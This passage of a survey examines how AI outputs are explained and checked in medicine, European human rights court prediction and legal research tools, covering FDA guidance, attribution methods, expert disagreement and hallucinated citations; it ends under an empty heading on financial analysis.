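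The "basis" of a recommendation could mean the medical evidence for it or whatever the software actually used. An LLM's written reasons can give the medical evidence without showing what the model used. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that suppliers state the software's purpose, the patients it suits and the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. Most of this describes the software in general rather than how it reached a particular recommendation. A US lender, by contrast, must name the factors it actually scored when it refuses an applicant.

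The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026, and the current version dates from 29 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Previously, software had to offer a list of options to avoid regulation. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA will no longer enforce the rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, provided it meets the other criteria. A list may not be safer, even though it invites the doctor to choose. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong first choice far more often when it headed a list of five.

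The agency also considers how quickly the professional has to decide. Under the new guidance, software for time-critical decisions may fail the independent-review test, although Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The agency considers the degree of automation as well, according to the National Law Review. It makes sense to apply both factors to written explanations. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words in the radiology experiment, and an emergency doctor may not have time to read that much, let alone check it.

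Covington points out that the guidance does not cover software for patients. The guidance's test depends on what a professional can review, so it is little help when no professional makes the decision.

### Testing the decisions instead

Another view is that regulators should ask how often the software is right and care less about its reasons. Suppose a regulator lets an AI write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and supervision loosens in stages:

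| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

Physician review can reveal common mistakes whatever reasons the AI gives. If physicians found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate would probably be below 3 per cent, and after 500 without an error, below 0.6 per cent. Rare mistakes are harder to catch. If a dangerous prescription occurs once in 1,000 patients, there is a 61 per cent chance that none will occur in the first 500. The reviewers also judge decisions rather than results, because a cream takes weeks to work and a reasonable prescription can still fail.

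The FDA is considering a related approach in a discussion paper, published in August 2026, on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper covers evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards. One idea is to require some devices to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's paper also proposes classifying risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, supports that approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

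Outcome tests have an advantage over explanations that haven't been shown to help doctors catch errors. But a doctor can't tell from an error rate whether the model is wrong about her patient, and she still has to give that patient a reason for the treatment. Acne is also well suited to outcome tests, because patients are plentiful and a wrong cream seldom does lasting harm. Yu and colleagues, who capped each disease at 20 records, found only 158 suitable records for nine rare blood diseases at a large hospital. A hospital could wait years for its first 500 cases of diseases like these, and until then its doctors would have to check the model's arguments one patient at a time.

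## Predicting judgments of the European Court of Human Rights

A court must give the losing side reasons, whereas a regulator may accept software with a low error rate even if nobody can explain its outputs. Much of the research on explaining legal predictions uses judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which are in a public database. The Court hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. For example, Article 6 protects the right to a fair trial and Article 10 freedom of expression.

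In the standard task, a model reads the facts section of a judgment and predicts which articles the state violated. An easier version asks only which articles the applicant claimed the state had violated. A more realistic version gives the model these claims, which the judges also know, and asks which of them succeeded. The researchers mostly want to help applicants and lawyers find relevant facts and arguments, not to replace judges. (The EU's AI Act treats software that helps judges apply the law as high-risk.)

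### What a legal reason has to do

An attribution method identifies the parts of a text that affected a model's output, but a court giving legal reasons must state a rule, apply it to the facts and answer the losing side. Under Article 10, the Court asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression and whether the interference had a basis in law, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the Court found the restriction proportionate because it accepted that such papers could carry messages from outside and that prison staff could not reasonably check them all.

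If a model predicts this outcome and LIME highlights "prison" and "security", the highlights may be entirely faithful, but the prisoner can't learn from them which of the four questions decided the case or why the argument for receiving the papers failed. *The black box problem revisited* similarly says that legal software should supply the relevant rules and proper arguments along with the decision.

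### Facts written after the decision

In 2016, Aletras and colleagues predicted the Court's decisions with linear models of word counts and topics. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) report in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* that neural networks later did better. They point out that this work left out much of what judges consider, above all earlier cases and legal argument.

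A more damaging objection is that the facts section may itself reveal the outcome. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that court staff draft this section during the proceedings and finalise it only after the judges have decided. A drafter who knows that the state lost may describe its failures in more detail, and a model could then infer the outcome from how the facts are written. Other researchers therefore reserve the word "forecasting" for predictions from documents that existed before the decision, and have found forecasting harder.

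This also affects explanations, because a highlighted passage may show what the drafter thought would support the judgment, which is not necessarily what persuaded the judges.

### Choosing paragraphs instead of words

Chalkidis and colleagues built a model that selects its own evidence for the easier task of predicting the applicant's claims. It selects whole paragraphs because a paragraph in these judgments usually makes sense alone. The model scores each paragraph from 0 to 1, discards those that score 0.5 or less and predicts the claims from the rest. Training steers it towards keeping about 30 per cent of the paragraphs and rewards it when its selection works better than a random one.

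To test whether the model depended on its selection, the researchers gave it different parts of each text:

| Paragraphs used | F1 (per cent) |
|---|---|
| All | 72.8 |
| Only the selected ones | 70.5 |
| Only the others | 55.9 |

The selected paragraphs were nearly enough for prediction by themselves. But the others still allowed predictions far better than random guessing, which scored 30.8, so the selection did not contain everything useful. The paragraphs also exchange information inside the network before the selection, so a selected paragraph can carry information from a discarded one, and a reader who sees only the selection can't tell when this has happened.

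A lawyer with experience of the Court marked the paragraphs that supported the claims in 50 cases. For each case, the researchers compared these with the same number of paragraphs ranked highest by the model. On average, 53.6 per cent matched, against 35.1 per cent for random paragraphs. Some mismatches were clearly errors by the model. It treated mentions of health problems and medical examinations as signs of a claim under Article 3, which prohibits torture, even without concrete evidence of ill-treatment.

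Experts' time is expensive, so the researchers also tried a free substitute for the lawyer's marks, the paragraphs that the judges cite in their reasoning. These gave the same ranking of methods. But the lawyer found the citations incomplete, and some paragraphs were cited only for technical reasons.

### The word "represented"

T.Y.S.S and colleagues found that models trained on an earlier collection of cases relied on cues with no legal meaning. The Court had rejected about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases as inadmissible on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline, without examining the complaint, and the collection labelled them all "no violation". The facts of these cases almost always began with a stock sentence about the applicant and the applicant's lawyer. In other judgments this information is in a separate section, which the collection left out. The word "represented" therefore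 signalled "no violation", and adding it to the facts of a case with a violation could reverse a model's prediction.

Paragraph numbers also indicated the answer, because they start lower in inadmissible cases. One model's F1 fell from 81 to 51 per cent when the researchers deleted the numbers from the test cases.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, later checked the labels. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation", only 652 were cases in which the Court had examined the complaint and found no violation. Most of the others were inadmissible, and in some the Court had actually found a violation.

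To find further cues, T.Y.S.S and colleagues trained small decision trees on the words in each case and listed the words that best predicted the outcome. An expert on the Court then picked out the ones with no legal relevance. Next, the researchers added networks to predict these words, the country and the length of the text from the main model's internal vectors. They trained the main model to make the added networks' predictions fail while still predicting the outcome.

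They then used integrated gradients to rank the paragraphs and compared the top ones with paragraphs that experts had marked. The table shows the percentage that matched.

| Task | Random paragraphs | Original model | Paragraph numbers removed | All known cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there any violation? | 28.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Which articles did the applicant claim? | 36.7 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
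| Which articles did the state violate? | 36.7 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 |
| Which of the claims succeeded? | 36.7 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 44.9 |

Compared with removing only the paragraph numbers, the gains were small but statistically significant in three of the four tasks. On the first task, the original model's top paragraphs matched the expert's barely more often than random ones did, yet its F1 (81.2 per cent) was almost the same as the final model's (81.5 per cent).

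These results are a good argument for collecting experts' marks. When the researchers removed cues that no lawyer would defend, the models' explanations came closer to the experts' marks. But more than half of the paragraphs still didn't match. The remaining mismatch could come from other cues, errors in integrated gradients, or the particular choices of the person who marked the case.

### Two experts, different passages

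Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, tested that last possibility. Two specialists in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases. For each article the applicant had invoked, they predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction, which produced 76 pairs of highlighted texts. One of the specialists was the expert who had sorted the misleading words in the 2022 study.

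The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. It averaged 0.24 and never exceeded 0.56. To see what 0.24 means, take a case of average length, 2,764 words, in which one expert highlights 485 words and the other 373, also the averages. They would share about 150 words, compared with about 65 if they had highlighted at random. (This ignores the fact that the researchers left out common words such as "the".)

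Much of the disagreement came from the question the experts were asked rather than from careless reading. Agreement was lower on Article 6, on secondary claims that the Court's database leaves out, and in longer cases. Kappa averaged 0.15 or less for both Article 6 and the omitted claims. Article 6 covers many separate rights, including a hearing within a reasonable time, and the experts did not know which of them the applicant had invoked. The experts agreed more in cases where the judges had disagreed with one another. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law on those points may have since become settled.

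The paper also reports that the experts' highlights overlapped more when the experts predicted different outcomes. This finding is unreliable because the paper's definition of the variable implies the opposite.

A model that matched one expert perfectly would therefore score poorly against the other. A single lawyer's marks, like those on the 50 cases used by Chalkidis and colleagues, are only one defensible reading. But the models' kappa with either expert was only about 0.09 to 0.12, half the kappa between the two experts. Models that were also given the text of the article predicted outcomes better but agreed with the experts no more closely.

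Human highlights are most useful for catching a model that relies on something no expert would accept. They can't show that an explanation is faithful, because a faithful explanation of a bad model should differ from what a lawyer would highlight.

### When the applicant loses

Most of these tests concern violations, but an applicant who loses needs an explanation most. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, trained a model to distinguish successful claims, failed claims and articles that the applicant had not invoked. The model identified 78 per cent of successful claims but only 10 per cent of failed ones.

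They then compared two attribution methods with the paragraphs the judges had cited and found almost no correlation (at most 0.094 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). When they removed information about legal concepts, such as types of legal argument, from the model's internal vectors, its predictions hardly changed. The model may have been using other information that correlates with the outcome, although the method removes only information that a linear classifier could detect.

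### What lawyers think of highlighted text

Several studies have asked lawyers to assess explanations. In *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective*, Górski and Ramakrishna (2021) had legal professionals judge the accuracy of explanations from LIME, SHAP and the gradient-based method Grad-CAM for a classifier of legal texts. They also asked what qualities the lawyers wanted in a legal decision system, as a pilot for a larger study. The lawyers' ratings measure how plausible the explanations are, not how faithful they are to the classifier.

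Namazov and colleagues combined a lawyer's judgement with tests of faithfulness. They trained a new classifier on corrected data and extracted passages with two methods. MaRC searches for a short set of passages that preserves the prediction when everything else is hidden. ISR tries several attribution methods on each case and keeps the passages whose removal changes the output most. MaRC did well on the faithfulness measures. It scored 0.61 for how well the passages alone preserve the prediction, compared with 0.25 for random passages.

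A legal expert then read the passages from ten cases in which the Court had found a violation. She judged whether they supported that finding and whether they were sufficient to reach it. MaRC's passages met neither criterion in seven cases, and ISR's met neither in nine. Many were fragments, such as "stated that, based" or "sold the". The passages that a second expert had marked in the same cases were sufficient far more often, although they were shorter in total than MaRC's (3,959 tokens against 5,183).

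The classifier may still have used the fragments. If so, the explanation is faithful but useless to a lawyer, and the classifier needs replacing. But the test put the methods at a disadvantage, because the expert saw the passages without the surrounding text, whereas a lawyer with the whole judgment could read the rest of each sentence. The faithfulness scores are also open to doubt, because neither MaRC nor ISR performed best when the researchers deleted the highlighted words and retrained the classifier.

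Other studies found more favourable responses. *Artificial intelligence and renegotiation of commercial lease contracts* (2022) describes a survey of 138 people with legal backgrounds, who saw a model's prediction about a lease dispute and then a SHAP explanation. The judges became markedly more confident in the prediction, but some other groups did not. In *Vichara* (2026), three practising advocates rated LLMs' explanations of predicted outcomes in Indian appeals for clarity, usefulness and how well they linked the parts of the argument. Readers' confidence and clarity ratings do not show whether an explanation accurately describes how the model reached its prediction.

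### Putting the conclusion first

Lawyers explain their conclusions through written arguments rather than highlighted text. US law students learn a format called CREAC, which stands for conclusion, rule, explanation, application (or analysis) and conclusion. In *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that LLMs should justify their answers in a similar order. Their prompt asks for an answer, two or three key facts, an analysis that connects the facts to the answer, and a final conclusion.

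They tested four models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on 1,618 yes-or-no questions. Two of the question sets were about law, but no question concerned the European Court of Human Rights. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Prompt | Consumer contracts | Hearsay | All four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 93.9 | 49.5 | 80.9 |
| Reason step by step, then answer | 91.5 | 49.7 | 78.6 |
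| Conclusion first | 96.1 | 54.5 | 83.9 |

The hearsay questions come closest to applying law to facts, because they require deciding whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay under a US rule. Answers in the new format were correct only slightly more often than chance on these questions, and there were only 94 of them.

When the researchers removed the instructions about presentation, average accuracy fell by 32.9 points, and on financial questions it fell from 95.5 to 35.1 per cent. These drops are the least convincing evidence that the format itself matters, despite being the strongest on paper. The same models scored 94.3 per cent on the financial questions when they gave only an answer, so they clearly didn't need the format to answer correctly. More likely, the scoring program often failed to find the answer in less orderly text.

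The paper also reports faithfulness scores, but these measure only surface features. An explanation earns full marks for terminology if it contains at least five words from a list of professional terms, and other points for phrases such as "based on" or for numbers and quotations. A justification unrelated to the model's answer could earn every point. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can score well despite factual errors, and that a well-organised justification may make a wrong answer more convincing.

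If anything, putting the conclusion first gives the justification less influence on the answer, because an LLM's reasons can affect only what it writes after them. Here they can matter only if the model's final conclusion differs from its first.

Qian and colleagues reasonably reply that legal theory separates how someone reaches a decision from how they defend it. A judge doesn't have to record her first hunch. But a higher court can overturn her decision if her published reasons are wrong, and lawyers will expect her to apply the same rule in the next case. An LLM's justification doesn't constrain its later answers in this way unless it reflects how the model decides.

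### Complete reasoning, unrelated predictions

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5.4, on recent Article 10 cases. They gave it the facts and the relevant national law, along with either an expert's outline of the four questions, the Court's official guide to the article, or no guidance on how to reason. Three senior law students compared the answers for 22 cases with the Court's reasoning.

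| Guidance | Share of the four steps present | Thoroughness (out of 5) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's outline | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| Official guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |

Always answering "violation" would also have been right 77 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent means only one more correct case. The outline made the reasoning more thorough but didn't improve the predictions. Across cases, thoroughness and correctness were practically unrelated (correlation 0.08).

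Raina and colleagues' reading of individual cases supports their view that the reasoning is shallow, though that seems harsh given the students' marks. In *Tergek*, the model wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a finding that the interference was unlawful. Under Article 10, that finding would have settled the case in the prisoner's favour, but the model moved on to the next question without adopting or rejecting it. It also missed the practical point about checking large numbers of printouts. The comparison with the Court was partly unfair, because the Court knew from the parties' submissions that they agreed on lawfulness, and the model did not have those submissions.

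The model also produced between 1,700 and 3,600 tokens of hidden reasoning per case, which its supplier does not release. The students judged only the final text, so their marks can't show whether it describes how the model reached its prediction. Changing a fact that the justification relies on would be a better test. For example, if the model cites the risk of smuggled messages, researchers could rewrite the case so that the prisoner received sealed books from a publisher, and see whether the prediction changes.

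### What can the person contest?

The table below compares models that predict the Court's judgments with models that predict reoffending from the seven columns of the COMPAS data. It lists what someone could dispute if they received an explanation of each kind of prediction.

| Point in dispute | Scores for seven columns | Highlighted paragraphs | Written legal justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact is wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
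| A fact should not count | Yes | Yes, if the highlight shows which fact mattered | Yes |
| The rule is wrong | No rule to dispute | No rule to dispute | Yes |
| The rule does not fit the facts | No | No | Yes |

If a defendant's record lists three earlier offences instead of two, he can correct that cell, run the model again and see exactly how much the error changed his score. He can also argue that his age should not count against him. But the table has no column for explaining that one offence was trivial, and the score comes with no legal reason that he could contest. The score predicts what he will do, while the judge has to decide what the law allows the court to do to him and give the legal reasons herself.

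An applicant who receives a written justification from an LLM can dispute far more than a defendant who receives a score, including the choice of rule and how it was applied. But if she shows that the stated reason is wrong, the model may give the same answer for a different reason, whereas the defendant can check whether successfully disputing a point changes his score.

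## Legal research tools that answer with citations

A lawyer can ask a legal research tool a question in ordinary language and get a written answer with links to statutes and court decisions. The links are a form of explanation that lets her check the answer by reading the sources. Unlike word scores or written reasons, they aren't meant to show how the model reached its answer, so it hardly matters whether they are faithful to its reasoning.

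### How a tool finds its sources

The research tools of LexisNexis and of Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An LLM alone answers from what it learned in training, as in a closed-book exam. A RAG system looks up documents first. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools and found mistakes that arose at every step:

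1. The software turns the question into a vector and searches its database for passages with similar vectors. Similar wording doesn't guarantee legal relevance. For a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI found a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated concept.
2. It passes a few of the documents to the LLM. Some may not apply to the question. When the researchers asked about a deadline in bankruptcy law, Lexis+ AI used a case about deadlines in the tax court.
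3. The LLM writes an answer from the question and the documents, and may misread them. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the game Second Life. The passage actually described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game.
4. The tool attaches citations. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it adds citations after writing the answer and omits cases that the database marks as no longer good law. If so, the claims most likely to be false are the ones without a link.

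Mistakes can also build on one another. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the search matched the name "Luther". The case is real, but another judge decided it.

### Invented, misstated and overruled cases

The best-known error is the invented case. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Anyone can catch this error by looking up the citation. Software can too, so retrieval tools seldom invent sources. Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, found that academic search tools almost never invent them, because ordinary code checks every reference against an index.

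A citation can point to a real case that doesn't support the claim. Westlaw's tool cited the US Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money. The Court had held the opposite. Looking up the citation would only confirm that *Robers* exists, so the lawyer has to read the decision. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer whose AI tool had invented quotations filed a corrected brief. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

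A lawyer can read the case a tool cites and still miss that the answer relies on overruled law. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a different case that describes *Casey* and has not been overturned. A lawyer who opened *Reynolds* would have found the standard there, next to a symbol marking *Reynolds* as good law. To find the mistake, she would have had to look up *Casey* in a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision.

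### The Stanford evaluation

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested such claims by putting 202 questions to the three tools and to GPT-4 without a database. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 depended on place or date, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false assumption.

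An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as accurate if it was correct and had valid sources, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but had no sources. A fourth person graded a sample of 48 answers without seeing the first grades, and gave the same grade in 85 per cent of cases.

| Tool | Accurate (per cent) | Incomplete (per cent) | Hallucinated (per cent) | Average length (words) |
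|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20 | 62 | about 17 | 175 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate was as low as Lexis+ AI's only because it so often gave incomplete answers. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated. Westlaw's long answers gave it more chances to make a mistake, since one false statement was enough for an answer to fail.

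These figures combine wrong answers with correct answers that had the wrong support. The researchers judged the sources only when the answer was correct, so the figures don't measure how often citations are bad. The researchers also deliberately chose hard questions, so the rates may be lower in everyday use.

The causes of hallucination differed between the tools. Poor searching contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20 per cent of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28 per cent of Lexis+ AI's and 61 per cent of Westlaw's. A better search engine would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

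### Evaluations since then

Newer tests have had mixed results. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to about 200 research questions without knowing who or what had written each answer. Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69 per cent. The legal products and ChatGPT both scored 80 per cent for accuracy, but the legal products scored six points higher for the quality of their sources. The companies behind the legal products could withdraw before publication, and neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. The lawyers who answered the questions may also have lost marks for writing shorter answers.

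The two big suppliers did much worse in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a test of 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 US states. Westlaw's survey tool got 58 per cent right and Lexis+ AI got 64 per cent, while always answering "yes" would have scored 50 per cent. STARA, a research system that some of the researchers had helped to build, scored 83 per cent.

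The answer key came from government attorneys, who had missed some laws. Correcting for these omissions raised STARA's score to 92 per cent, but the researchers did not make the same correction for the commercial tools. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to shorten the background to each question.

The two evaluations tested different products on different tasks, so they can't show whether the technology has improved since 2024. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same criticism of legal AI research in general, and adds that evaluations appear slowly while the products change fast. The subtler errors persist. Hicks describes recent tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

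### Invented cases in court

Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI invented. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks says more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the false material came mostly from general chatbots.

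The problem may have peaked. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and he attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. Some of the decline may disappear as he keeps finding older cases. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), but the current figures imply at least 900 from before 2026. The database also includes only errors that a court noticed, and judges are more likely to notice a case that doesn't exist than a real one that a lawyer has misdescribed.

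Lawyers in most US states must already work competently and supervise their assistants, and newer rules mention citations specifically. One state now requires filings to include a verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty, and the state's courts must adopt policies on generative AI, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

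Many courts only issue a warning, but penalties can be severe. A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the attorney to pay nearly 39,000 dollars to the lawyers who had exposed his false citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In Britain, the barrister Lee (2026) has counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases of AI hallucination in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. A barrister there relied on a ruling that an AI had invented in a 16-million-pound dispute between oil companies (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts*, 2026).

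### The case for explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI draws a proposed path through a maze. Finding a path can take a long time, but a person can quickly follow the drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, they can ignore it and search for themselves, so even an AI that is often wrong can be useful.

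Highlighted text passes this test only for some questions. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm the answer. If the question is whether a film review is positive, highlighted praise isn't enough, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, it matters little whether the explanation is faithful to how the AI reached its answer. For example, a path drawn through a maze is just as useful if the AI found the exit another way.

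They support this with 29 experiments from earlier studies, counting an experiment as a success if a person with an AI did better than either did alone. By their classification, the explanation allowed verification in five experiments, and all five succeeded. Of the other 24, 21 failed. The remaining three succeeded, but in those the pair also did better than either alone when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

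The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and some of those decisions could have gone the other way. For example, they decided that written reasons for answers about long texts allowed verification in one experiment, where people could question the AI, but not in another. None of the experiments concerned legal research.

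Citations fit the theory well when a lawyer asks whether any court has accepted a certain argument, since one valid case is enough. But usually she needs to know what the law is, so she must also be sure that no stronger case contradicts the one cited. Fok and Weld discuss a similar problem with a maze that has three exits. A path to one exit does little to show which exit is nearest, because a person needs the shortest path to each of the three to compare them.

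### What checking costs

To check a citation properly, a lawyer has to read and understand the source, find out whether it is still good law and compare it with the claim. Magesh and colleagues point out that checking every statement this way uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, but skipping the checks neglects her professional duties.

Software can do some of the work, but not yet reliably. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of the errors, but its F1 score was only 55.0 per cent. Together these figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. GPT-5 needed an average of 15 steps per excerpt, and all the models struggled with the subtler errors.

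In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a similar tool for medicine called SourceCheckup, which uses GPT-4 to check whether a cited source supports a medical statement. Its results matched the judgements of a panel of doctors 88 per cent of the time. The researchers ran it on over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources from five LLMs' answers to 1,200 questions.

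That is about seven pairs per answer, so it matters whether researchers grade statements or whole answers. If each statement independently had a 95 per cent chance of being supported, all seven would be supported in only 70 per cent of answers. SourceCheckup's test is also easier to pass than that of Magesh and colleagues, who checked whether the answer was right under current law. SourceCheckup checks only whether the source supports the statement. An answer based on an outdated medical guideline could pass, just as the answer about abortion law would have passed with *Reynolds* as its source.

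### Citations that nobody opens

A citation protects a lawyer only if she reads the source, and having one may make her less likely to read it. In October 2026 a federal court examined filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, according to *Commit or Abstain?*. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who wrongly believed that her AI platform was connected to Westlaw and checked its own citations. Invented cases ended up in eight filings.

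Reading the source may not be enough either. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, most physicians who had the right answer switched to the LLM's wrong one when they thought a source supported it. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) did catch such errors, finding that the AI tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis wrote reasonable-sounding text that often misdescribed the cases.

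### What the answer leaves out

Afane and colleagues asked legal research tools which states may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. Alabama may, but Alaska may not. Westlaw's tool wrongly included Alaska and cited unrelated sections of Alaska law, so a lawyer who read them could have found the mistake. Lexis+ AI wrongly omitted Alabama, so a lawyer would have had no citation to check for that state.

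Lexis+ AI often made this error, finding only 29 per cent of the laws in the answer key. Westlaw's tool found 91 per cent, but it was wrong about half the time when it answered "yes". A lawyer who checks every citation can catch Westlaw's wrong answers but not the laws Lexis+ AI leaves out, so the omissions are more dangerous. Someone who checks nothing might prefer Lexis+ AI, which was right more often when it listed a state.

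Only a separate search can reveal a case or statute that the answer left out. In court, the other side's lawyer has a reason to do that search, but a client who asks for advice on a contract has no opposing lawyer to do it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool that partly solves this problem for summaries of testimony by showing the lawyer which facts were omitted. This is possible because the full transcript is available, whereas nobody has a complete list of relevant cases to compare with a legal research answer.

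### Why a credit score has no citation

A loan officer cannot open a source for the loan applicant's 550 points. She can confirm the two defaults in the bank's records and redo the arithmetic, but neither check shows that the applicant will fail to repay. The penalty of 40 points per default summarises what happened to thousands of other borrowers. The closest equivalent to a citation would be a list of similar past applicants and their outcomes, which would include both people who repaid and people who did not.

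None of the experiments in Fok and Weld's collection that used column scores allowed verification, including those on lending, income and reoffending. Fok and Weld note that such outcomes depend partly on chance and on facts that neither the person nor the AI can see.

Citations can't confirm a model's predictions, whether the model reads text or a table. If it reads a loan applicant's letter and predicts default, no sentence in the letter can confirm the prediction, just as no sentence in a hospital note can confirm a prognosis. But an answer about how many times the applicant has defaulted can cite a cell in a table. Legal research suits citations because courts and legislatures make law largely by writing it down, so the text a lawyer opens may itself be the rule she is looking for.

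## Financial analysts and company reports read by a language model

An analyst who asks an LLM for a company's debt can check the figure in the annual report, much as a lawyer can look up a cited statute. Financial analysts study companies to advise investors on buying or selling shares. In the United States they rely mainly on company filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including annual reports (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and earnings releases. They also listen to earnings calls, in which managers discuss the results and take questions. Analysts copy figures from these sources into spreadsheets, calculate growth and margins, and judge how confident the managers sound.

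If an LLM does the reading, the analyst needs to trace each kind of output differently:

- a figure to its page, company, period and unit
- a calculation to its formula and inputs, each with its own source
- a judgement of tone to the passage that supports it

*Auditable by Construction* (2026) argues that every claim in an LLM's financial analysis should be traceable to its sources and open to human review. It bases this partly on the 2011 guidance for bank models, which regulators have since replaced. A simpler reason for traceability is that clients ask analysts where their numbers come from.

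### What finance professionals ask for

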